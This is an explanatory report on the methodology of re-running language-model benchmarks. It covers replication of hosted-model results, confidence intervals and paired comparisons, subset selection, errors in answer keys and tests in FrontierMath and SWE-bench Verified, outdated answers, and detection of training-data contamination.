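The bridge calculation uses the old model's published score without checking it. A more careful design also repeats the old run. In *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, Joshi (2026) repeated the run behind the earlier chess study's main finding and then tested later models.

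In Regent Chess, each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. The piece with royal status is called the Regent, and capturing it wins the game. On each turn, the model chooses a move and also names squares where the opponent's Regent might be, with a probability for each. The game program records the Regent's true location. In the original study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made 62 captures on squares to which it had given at least a 50% probability of holding the Regent, but only one of those squares held it.

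For the new study, Joshi scored every named square. In the formula, p is the probability the model stated, y is 1 if the Regent was there and 0 if not, and N is the number of pieces the opponent had left:

score = average of (p − y)² − average of (1/N − y)²

The second term is the error of a player who considers all the pieces equally likely, so a positive score means the model did worse than an even guess. With ten pieces left, assigning a probability of 0.8 to a wrong square gives an error of 0.64, compared with 0.01 for the even guess.

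Joshi ran the same model again on new games, 100 with the old configuration and 100 with a rebuilt one, back to back on the same day. The two differed in six ways:

- the connection to the provider
- whether the model gave its move and its probabilities in one reply or two
- how the prompt described the model's own position
- the reasoning setting
- the sampling settings
- the version label on the rules document

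Joshi then used the rebuilt configuration for longer runs and later models. The table gives the results with a limit of 4,096 output tokens, except for GPT-5.6, which had 16,384:

| Model | Configuration | Games | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (original study) | old | 60 | +0.0696 | +0.0428 to +0.0937 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same-day rerun) | old | 100 | +0.0530 | +0.0329 to +0.0714 |
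| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (same-day rerun) | rebuilt | 100 | +0.0101 | −0.0036 to +0.0234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (longer run) | rebuilt | 150 | +0.0242 | +0.0108 to +0.0363 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | rebuilt | 150 | −0.0131 | −0.0155 to −0.0108 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | rebuilt | 75 | −0.0136 | −0.0183 to −0.0091 |
| GPT-5.6 | rebuilt, adapted | 75 | −0.0069 | −0.0106 to −0.0032 |

The finding recurred with the old configuration. The score was 0.0166 lower than in the original study, but the interval for that difference runs from −0.0483 to +0.0157, so it is unclear whether the hosted model had changed since then. The rebuilt configuration lowered the score by a further 0.0429 (interval 0.0182 to 0.0667), which is most of the original effect, for the same model on the same day. Because all six components changed together, the result doesn't show which ones mattered.

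The later models did better than an even guess. This is consistent with the successful rerun, which used the same model and configuration on different games. That rerun showed that the original result didn't depend on the first set of games, but it didn't test other models. The rebuilt configuration alone can't explain the reversal, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still did worse than guessing in the longer run. In that run, 8 of its 120 confident captures were correct, compared with 65 of 106 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

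Joshi tested the later models only with the rebuilt configuration, so how they would do with the old one is unknown. Flash and Flash-Lite are also different product tiers, so the improvement may not come from the newer release. The size of the scores is also hard to compare, because the later models named about eight squares per turn and the older one between four and five. Joshi had tried to prevent this by asking for a probability for every piece, but the share of valid answers early in the games then fell from 90% to 25%. All the results come from one game against one simple computer opponent.

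Joshi recommends that any claim about a hosted model state the model's name, when it was tested, how it was questioned and scored, and the settings it ran under. A later researcher who had only the name couldn't have known which of the results in the table's first three rows to expect.

### Changed behaviour and lost capability

A 2023 dispute over ChatGPT shows how much the wording of a claim can matter. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tests to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether a number was prime. In the figures first published, as reported in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June. Many people concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

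Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. On their reading, both versions were guessing, and only the default answer had changed.

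In a later version of their paper, Chen and colleagues used 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. A model that calls every number prime would score only 50% on this set, well below GPT-4's initial 84.0%. The two groups' results probably disagree because they chose composites differently. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and more than half of such numbers are even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30.

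The gap between the March and June versions of GPT-4 also depended on the prompt, which included an instruction to think step by step. The June version did not follow the instruction and replied with about four characters on average, compared with 638 for the March version. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so the gap shrank from 33 points to about nine.

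In a test of 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests unedited fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and these made it fail. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 52% of the March programs and 70% of the June programs were correct. The results therefore weakened the claim that GPT-4 returns code that runs unedited, but strengthened the claim that it can solve these problems.

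Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as the difference between a model's behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt, and its capability, which that prompt may or may not elicit. They summed up the dispute in a talk that October by saying that there was no evidence of lost capability, but that eliciting it took slightly different prompts (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). The corrected scores on the programming problems support them, but the case is weaker for the prime numbers, because nobody in this exchange showed that the June version could still match the March score with another prompt. They also accept that a change in behaviour can harm a company whose software depends on the old replies as much as a lost capability can.

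When a new model does unexpectedly badly in a re-run meant to test capability, researchers should read some of the failed answers and try another prompt before reporting that the model can't do the task. If the claim is instead about what users receive, they should score the answers as given.

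## How many of the questions must be run

A random subset of the questions is enough when the difference between the old and new results is large. If a current model gives true answers to 90 of 100 randomly chosen TruthfulQA questions, the margin of error is about six points, so researchers don't need to run the other 717 questions to reject the claim that language models can't get beyond 58%.

Claims about individual categories or rare errors need a full run. TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, so a random sample of 100 includes fewer than three per category on average. If a model answers only eight of the 817 questions falsely, a random sample of 100 will contain none of those eight about one time in three.

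### The error in a single score

The standard error (SE) measures how much a score typically varies by chance. If a model answers a proportion p of n randomly drawn questions correctly, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 58% on 817 questions, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 817) = 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.4 points, in each direction. For the same score on 100 questions, the standard error is 4.9 points and the interval extends 9.7 points each way. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many questions.

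Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this formula by treating a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The margin of 3.4 points therefore describes how well the score estimates performance on questions like these. Some claims concern only the score on this fixed benchmark, for example that 58% is still the best result on TruthfulQA. For those, a full run removes the sampling error entirely, because it leaves no question out. If researchers run only n of the N questions, they can multiply the standard error by √((N − n) / (N − 1)). The margins for a score of 58% are:

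| Questions run | Margin for questions like these | Margin for the 817 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.7 | ±13.3 |
| 100 | ±9.7 | ±9.1 |
| 200 | ±6.8 | ±5.9 |
| 400 | ±4.8 | ±3.5 |
| 817 | ±3.4 | 0 |

Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that most people who cite a benchmark care about the wider ability. But Lin and colleagues wrote the TruthfulQA questions themselves instead of drawing them at random from a list of all misconceptions, so the margin of 3.4 points probably understates the uncertainty about misconceptions in general. The models' scores, as estimated by GPT-judge, hardly changed when Lin and colleagues paraphrased the questions, which is some evidence that the exact wording matters little.

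The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Miller shows how wrong this assumption can be with DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. Its 9,622 questions come from 588 groups, and accounting for this grouping roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. TruthfulQA's questions don't share passages, but some overlap in subject. At least two are about vampires, and a model that gets one wrong may well get the other wrong too.

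### Repeated answers

Even a full run can give a different score the next day, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. Wang splits the total variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

For the fixed benchmark, only the variance between repeated answers to the same question matters. Suppose, as in Miller's example, that a model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The answer variance then averages 1/6 per question, so a single full run of 817 questions has a standard error of √(1/6 ÷ 817), or 1.4 points. Averaging five full runs reduces it to 0.6 points.

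Repeated runs help less for questions like these. In Miller's example, two answers per question reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. A common mistake is to treat five answers to each of 817 questions as 4,085 independent results. In Miller's example, this gives a standard error of 0.8 points instead of the correct 1.2. Such errors seem to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

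Setting the temperature to zero, as Lin and colleagues did for the main task, makes answers vary less. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it can change the score. The model may always get a question right that it used to answer correctly 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it used to answer correctly 40% of the time. This increases the differences between questions.

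### Comparing two models on the same items

When two models answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question. This is called a paired comparison. Suppose an old model answers 474 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly (58.0%) and a new one answers 584 correctly (71.5%), with this overlap:

| | New model correct | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model correct | 434 | 40 |
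| Old model wrong | 150 | 193 |

The new model corrects 150 old errors and makes 40 new ones. Each corrected error counts as +1, each new error as −1 and every other question as 0. The gain is the average of these values. With b corrected errors, c new errors and n questions:

gain = (b − c) / n = 110 / 817 = 13.5 points

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(190 − 14.8) / 817 = 1.6 points

The 95% interval for the gain runs from 10.3 to 16.6 points. With only the two averages, researchers would have to combine the standard errors of the separate scores, √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the gain. This gain is clear either way, but whether a smaller one is clear can depend on the method. If the new model corrected 60 errors and made 27 new ones, it would gain 4.0 points. The paired interval would run from 1.8 to 6.3 points, but the unpaired one would include zero.

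This calculation requires item-level results (the record of how each model answered each question), not just the averages. A new model that corrected 300 old errors and made 190 new ones would also rise from 58.0% to 71.5%, but the standard error of its gain would be 2.7 points instead of 1.6.

Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same questions. Lin and colleagues tested the largest model from each of four families. All four models failed to answer truthfully on 26.2% of the questions, and all four answered truthfully on 4.2%. If their errors had been independent, their individual scores would imply about 19% and 0.9%.

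Wang compared many pairs of models on several benchmarks and found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single score. Researchers can use this rule of thumb when item-level results are missing. For a 58% score on TruthfulQA, it gives 1.7 points, near the 1.6 in the example. Wang suspects the rule works because language models learn from similar data by similar methods, so it may be less reliable for comparing GPT-3 with a model from 2026.

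Pairing and repeated answers work best together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison with one answer per task needs a difference of about 11 points to be statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers lowers this to about eight points, and doing both lowers it to between two and four.

### Stored item-level results

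Researchers don't always have to run the old model again to make a paired comparison. AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a dataset from a Stanford University laboratory, stores the results of 150 models on all 817 questions in a table. Each cell contains 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an incorrect one, or a separate mark for a missing result. The data come from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing models from such tables.

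A researcher with a new open-weight model could run it on the same questions and compare it with any of the 150 models, counting the questions that only the new model gets right and those that only it gets wrong. The new run has to match the leaderboard's conditions, which the researcher can check by re-running one of the 150 as a bridge model. The table also shows which questions nearly every model gets wrong, so their answer keys are worth checking.

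But the table covers only MC1, the multiple-choice score that uses a single correct answer, so it can't show whether a model's written answers have become more truthful. It also leaves out GPT-3, because GPT-3 was never open-weight.

### How researchers choose a subset

The simplest method is to draw questions at random. This needs no information about earlier models, and the formulas above give the margin of error.

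Researchers can also draw the same number of questions from each category. Three from each of TruthfulQA's 38 categories would make a subset of 114. This includes every category but gives small ones too much influence on the score. The misconceptions category has 100 of the benchmark's 817 questions, so its average should count for 100/817 of the total score, not 1/38.

Other methods use the results of earlier models, called source models, on individual questions. Anchor Points groups questions on which the source models perform similarly and picks one from each group. If models that do well on one question about the law also do well on five others, that question can stand for all six.

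Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a discrimination a for each question. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for a question with a = 1 and 95% for one with a = 3, so the second question separates models with ability near its difficulty more sharply. The tinyBenchmarks method fits a more elaborate version of this formula, groups questions with similar estimates and picks the most typical question from each group.

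### How large a difference a subset can detect

In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) tested whether small subsets of a benchmark's questions rank models in the same order as the full benchmark. They used stored results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In each of 50 trials, they randomly split the models into source models, for selecting the questions, and target models, for testing the selection. They compared four selection methods with random sampling, mostly for subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions.

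For each subset, they looked for the smallest difference between two models' full-benchmark scores at which the subset put the better model first at least 80% of the time. Some of the results, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Questions | Selection | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 10 | random | 20 |
| MMLU | 10 | tinyBenchmarks | 12.5 |
| MMLU | 500 | random or tinyBenchmarks | 2 |
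| BIG-Bench Hard | 10 | Anchor Points | 6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 10 | tinyBenchmarks | 16 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 100 | tinyBenchmarks | 4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1,000 | tinyBenchmarks | 1 |

With ten questions, selecting them carefully helped a lot, but no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 6.5 points apart on GPQA. With about 250 questions (200 for GPQA), the smallest difference that could be ranked reliably was 2 points or less, and random sampling did about as well as the other methods.

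Models of the same size are harder to rank because their scores are closer together. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. Subsets of 25 questions could detect differences of 5 points at best, but 51% of the pairs of models differed by 5 points or less. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods could not reliably rank the 21% of pairs that were within 2 points of each other.

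They also tested whether the subsets predicted the ranking on a half of each benchmark that they had not used for the selection. Subsets chosen from a whole benchmark did so almost equally well, and subsets chosen separately for each subject did slightly worse.

Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time is a weaker requirement than showing that their difference is not due to chance. To find a true difference δ at least 80% of the time in a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, Miller gives this formula, in which V is the variance of the paired difference per question:

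n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

With V = 1/9, a value that Miller considers reasonable for models whose answers don't vary, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 970 questions. Under the same assumption, the smallest detectable difference is 3.3 points with all 817 TruthfulQA questions and 9.3 points with a random 100 of them. Differences are harder to detect when a model's answers vary. For a benchmark of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates a smallest detectable difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten.

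### Whether old subsets work for new models

Because Yauney and colleagues split the models at random, their source and target models were about equally strong. In a re-run, the new models are usually much stronger than the old ones. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested this situation with 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. First they chose source and target models at random. Then they used the weakest 50% of the models as sources and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error in predicting a target model's full score, in points:

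| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor Points, weighted | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Item response theory | 3.5 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The regression method learns from the source models how results on the sample relate to the full score. It did well on models similar to the source models, but its error rose almost fivefold on stronger ones, and running 200 questions instead of 50 barely helped. A relationship fitted to weak models may not hold for strong ones. The average of a random sample doesn't use the source models, so it worked equally well in both cases.

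Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) also starts with the average score on a random sample of questions. It then uses the source models' results to estimate whether the remaining questions are easier or harder for the target model, and adjusts the average to match. It was the only method that still beat plain random sampling on average for stronger models, but its advantage nearly disappeared with 200 questions.

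A subset chosen on old models is therefore risky for testing a much better new one. *Scales++* (2025) avoids part of this problem by selecting questions without using other models' scores, though it needs extra model calls to analyse every question first. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which chooses whole benchmarks instead of single questions, leaves open how quickly such a selection becomes outdated and recommends periodic full evaluations. For most re-runs of short benchmarks, a full run is cheap and is the safest choice. If it costs too much, a fresh random sample is the best default.

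### Missing items

Researchers sometimes intend to run a whole benchmark but lose some items to technical failures. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that require a model to fix real software bugs. According to an Epoch AI analysis reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, OpenAI could run only 477 of them when evaluating its o3 and o4-mini models, because of "infrastructure challenges".

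Suppose a model solved 334 of the 477 problems it attempted, a score of 70.0%. If it would have failed all 23 missing problems, its score on the whole benchmark would be 334/500, or 66.8%. If it would have solved them all, the score would be 357/500, or 71.4%. The score on the whole benchmark must fall within this range, however the model would have done on the missing problems.

If the 23 problems were missing at random, the full score would probably be within a point of 70.0%. But technical failures may be more common in large or complicated software projects, whose bugs may also be harder to fix. A report should therefore give the number of items run and the lowest and highest possible scores. Researchers can compare two models on the items that both completed, but the result applies only to those items.

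Researchers should decide in advance how to handle empty or cut-off replies. If the claim is about what users receive, these replies should count as failures. If the claim is about capability and the connection broke, researchers should run the item again. They should apply the same rule to every model, because otherwise they might repeat only the failures of the model they expect to do well.

### Questions filtered against GPT-3

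Running all the questions doesn't help if the selection of questions favours some models over others. TruthfulQA has this problem. Lin and colleagues removed every question that the largest GPT-3, with the standard prompt, consistently answered correctly over several attempts, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used what they learned to write 380 unfiltered questions, which they did not test on GPT-3.

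Suppose, as an extreme case, that two models each answer 30% of a large pool of questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If researchers keep only the questions the first model gets wrong, that model scores 0% on the remaining questions and the second still scores 30%, although the two are equally good.

Lin and colleagues' filter was less strict, but its effect is visible. The table shows average truth scores out of 100, which differ slightly from the percentages of true answers because they give partial credit. The filtered column is calculated from the other two:

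| Model | All 817 | 437 filtered | 380 unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 20.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 |
| The same, with the helpful prompt | 58.6 | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3, 350 million | 33.0 | 28.8 | 37.8 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.1 | 23.8 | 28.7 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29.3 | 28.9 | 29.8 |

The largest GPT-3 scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. The difference was five points for GPT-J and one for GPT-2. Across all the questions, GPT-3 scored five points lower than GPT-J, but on the unfiltered ones their scores were almost equal.

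Filtering also exaggerates how much truthfulness declines with size in the GPT-3 family. On the unfiltered questions, the score still falls from 37.8 for the smallest model to 28.4 for the largest, but the second-largest scores lowest. The decline in the GPT-Neo/J family, which Lin and colleagues did not use for filtering, is better evidence that the trend is real.

Later models gain an advantage over GPT-3 in the same way. If a new model scored 80% on both groups of questions, its lead over GPT-3 with the standard prompt would be 59 points on the full benchmark and 52 on the unfiltered questions. Its lead over GPT-3 with the helpful prompt, which gave GPT-3's best result, would be about 21 points on both, because the filter hardly affected scores with that prompt. The 58% from the helpful prompt is therefore a fairer starting point for measuring progress than the 20% from the standard prompt.

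Other benchmarks can have the same bias. A forum comment, *Quick list of some ways benchmarks might be (accidentally) misleading*, gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators designed it to be hard for the leading models of the time. Anyone re-running TruthfulQA can reduce the bias by reporting results for the filtered and unfiltered questions separately. Some bias may remain, because Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions after seeing which earlier questions GPT-3 got wrong.

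## Checking for wrong, outdated and leaked questions

Even a full run gives a misleading score if the answer key contains errors. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the key has the wrong answer for 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly would be marked wrong on those 50 and score 95%.

### How errors in the key limit strong models

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key and p the share of the other questions that the model answers correctly. On some of the wrongly keyed questions, the model may give the same wrong answer as the key. If m is the share of them on which this happens, then:

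score = p(1 − e) + m × e

With e at 5% and m at zero, models of different ability would get these scores:

| Questions truly answered correctly | Score | True error rate | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28.5% | 70% | 71.5% |
| 60% | 57.0% | 40% | 43.0% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 1% | 5.9% |
| 100% | 95.0% | 0% | 5.0% |

Errors in the answer key hardly change the result for the weakest model, but they account for more than four fifths of the apparent mistakes made by the model that is right 99% of the time. A benchmark can therefore be accurate enough for the models of its time but too inaccurate for models released five years later.

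A score of 98% on this benchmark would be suspicious. The correctly keyed questions contribute at most 950 of the 980 points, so the model must have matched the key's wrong answer on at least 30 of the other 50. Guessing among four options would produce about 12 such matches. The model has probably learned the key's errors from a copy of the benchmark in its training data. It may also have picked up the same errors from other text, if they are common mistakes. Reading the 30 answers can help decide between these explanations, because a model is unlikely to have learned a typing error from anywhere but the benchmark.

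The original TruthfulQA paper estimated that readers would dispute 2 to 6% of the verdicts, so a model that always agreed with those readers would score between 94% and 98%. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a new test of hallucination, also reports that TruthfulQA contains incorrect reference answers, that its metrics penalise models too heavily, and that it is saturated because it has entered training data. Wrong reference answers and excessive penalties usually make a model look worse than it is, while leaked questions make it look better, so a high TruthfulQA score is hard to interpret without checking the individual answers.

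### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very difficult mathematics problems, shows how many errors can survive expert review. Mathematicians checked every problem before publication. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through the set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the update of 12 June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

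The second review probably found so few errors because the problems are so hard that a reviewer can easily miss a small mistake in a long solution. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days.

If each of these errors made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 57% on the original Tiers 1–3, the easier part of the set, and 62% on Tier 4, the hardest part. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on Tiers 1–3. That may have been within five points of the highest score possible with that answer key, but a reader could have concluded that the model could not solve nearly half the problems.

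The table compares OpenAI's figures for the original problems with scores on the corrected set, which Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy, took from the LM Council leaderboard. The last column is calculated from the number of problems that Epoch AI changed:

| Model | Problems | Original score | Corrected score | Most that the correction could explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
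| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | 72.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tier 4 | 39.6% | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52.4% | 87.7% | 96.5% |

GPT-5.5's original Tier 4 score corresponds to solving 17 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Epoch AI corrected at most 12 of the 48 and removed seven, leaving 41. At best, the model had solved none of the removed problems and all 12 corrections turned a failure into a success, which would give it 29 of the 41, or 70.7%.

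Digital Applied attributes the near-doubling of GPT-5.5's score mostly to the correction, which may be right. But both Tier 4 scores are slightly higher than the correction alone could make them, even if every correction had helped, which is unlikely, so some of the increase must come from chance or different test conditions. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5's corrected score is about 75% and that Epoch AI tested all the models with its standard scaffold and maximum reasoning effort. The earlier run may have used other settings.

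Researchers who have kept the model's old answers can separate these effects by scoring those answers against both answer keys, so that any change in score comes from the key. Problems whose wording changed need a new run.

Digital Applied also reports that Epoch AI found the ranking of the models stayed similar. The errors therefore mainly undermined claims about absolute scores, such as the claim that the best models fail more than half of the hardest problems.

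### Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks often use automatic tests instead of reference answers, and the tests can be wrong too. In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a description of a software problem and the code as it was before the developers fixed it. The model's own fix has to pass tests that it can't see. The benchmark was already the result of a clean-up. In 2024, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

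OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions. One test required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix with a different name failed. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a fix for three faults. The remaining seven had other flaws.

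OpenAI audited problems that a strong model often failed, where flaws are more likely, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit 362 of them. If none of the 82 can be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so models may have had little room left for real improvement.

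Auditing only failures also tends to miss errors that favour the models. If a test lets a faulty fix pass, the problem looks solved and is unlikely to be audited. If researchers correct only the errors that lowered scores, scores will rise even if the key is wrong just as often in the models' favour. Researchers should therefore also check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

Newer benchmarks also need to be audited. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks, including overly strict tests.

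### Suspect questions in the response patterns

Few groups can afford to have six experts check every question. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford University developed a method for choosing which questions people should check first. According to *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they used statistics from measurement theory, the field behind educational testing, to find questions that unusually many models fail. A language model then examined these questions and gave reasons for sending some to human reviewers.

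One common statistic of this kind is the correlation between a model's result on one question and its score on all the others. Here is an invented example with five models:

| Score on the other questions | Ordinary question | Suspect question |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | wrong | right |
| 60% | wrong | right |
| 70% | right | wrong |
| 80% | right | wrong |
| 90% | right | wrong |
| Correlation | +0.87 | −0.87 |

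The better models answer the ordinary question correctly, but only the two weakest models agree with the answer key on the suspect question, which suggests that the key may be wrong. With real data, researchers would need many more than five models, because a single question can easily produce an odd pattern by chance.

Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions that the Stanford method flagged had demonstrable flaws. Truong says the method finds a majority of faulty questions, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how many it misses. Some of the flaws were in the scoring. For example, one benchmark accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Corrections can also change rankings. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place after the researchers revised the benchmark, whereas the order of models on FrontierMath hardly changed.

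TruthfulQA needs special care with this method. In the original study, larger models gave false answers more often than smaller ones, so a valid question can produce the same response pattern as a question with a wrong key. The method can also miss a wrong key that strong models have memorised, because their answers will match it. Response patterns are therefore useful for deciding which questions to check first, but a person still has to compare the key with a reliable source before changing it.

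### Outdated answers

Other answers were correct when written but are wrong now. Bang and colleagues give the example of a model whose training data ended in September 2023. When asked in December 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo, although Paris had hosted the games that summer. They classify this as a factuality failure, not a hallucination, because the answer agrees with the model's training data.

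An answer key can go out of date. For the question "Which city hosted the most recent Summer Olympics?", the answer key for a 2022 benchmark would list Tokyo. If the benchmark is re-run with the same key after the 2024 Paris Games, a newer model loses a point for correctly answering Paris, while an older model gains one for answering Tokyo. This can hide real progress by newer models.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2026) built a system that retrieves current facts and used it to examine five popular factuality benchmarks. They devised three measures of how outdated the benchmarks were and how much this affected the evaluation of eight models from different years. They found that a considerable portion of the questions was outdated, which made the assessments unreliable. Retrieval systems also make mistakes, so when a retrieved fact contradicts the answer key, that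 is a reason to check the question by hand.

The best way to repair an outdated question depends on the claim researchers want to test. If a question asks where the latest Summer Olympics were held, changing the answer from Tokyo to Paris is fair when the claim is about what users are told today. It is unfair to an older model when the claim is about how well models learn from their training data, since that model's data predates the Paris Games. Adding a date to the question solves this problem, because the latest Summer Olympics as of January 2022 will always be those in Tokyo, which both models' training data can be expected to cover. But the new wording makes it a slightly different question, so researchers have to test the older model on it again. If that model is no longer available, they can leave the question out of the comparison.

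Outdated answers are likely to be concentrated in certain subjects. In TruthfulQA, it makes sense to start with categories such as law, finance and politics, and with questions that contain words like "currently" or "most". Questions such as what happens when you smash a mirror are a lower priority because their answers won't change.

### Evidence that questions have leaked

Contamination means a model's training data contained benchmark questions or their answers. It raises scores without a matching gain in ability, so a re-run can overstate progress.

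Correct answers can be evidence of a leak when the question doesn't give enough information to reach them. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one case, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a detail it had apparently learned in training, that the developers had added this parameter in about version 4.1 of the software.

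OpenAI then looked for leaks more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the official fix for each problem and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for some problems, and Gemini did so when given only a problem's identification number.

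Such a test can prove that a model has seen a problem, but it can't measure how many points this added to the score. It also doesn't prove that the developer deliberately trained on the benchmark, because the problems come from public software projects that many developers use as training data. A model that can't recite a fix may still have learned something from it.

Researchers can estimate how much leaked questions affect scores by writing fresh questions that match the old ones in subject, style and difficulty. The best-known early example is GSM1k, a 2024 set of new school mathematics problems modelled on the older GSM8K benchmark. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. Other researchers have since written fresh questions for TruthfulQA, whose multiple-choice answers also contain a pattern that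 a model can exploit even if the questions haven't leaked.

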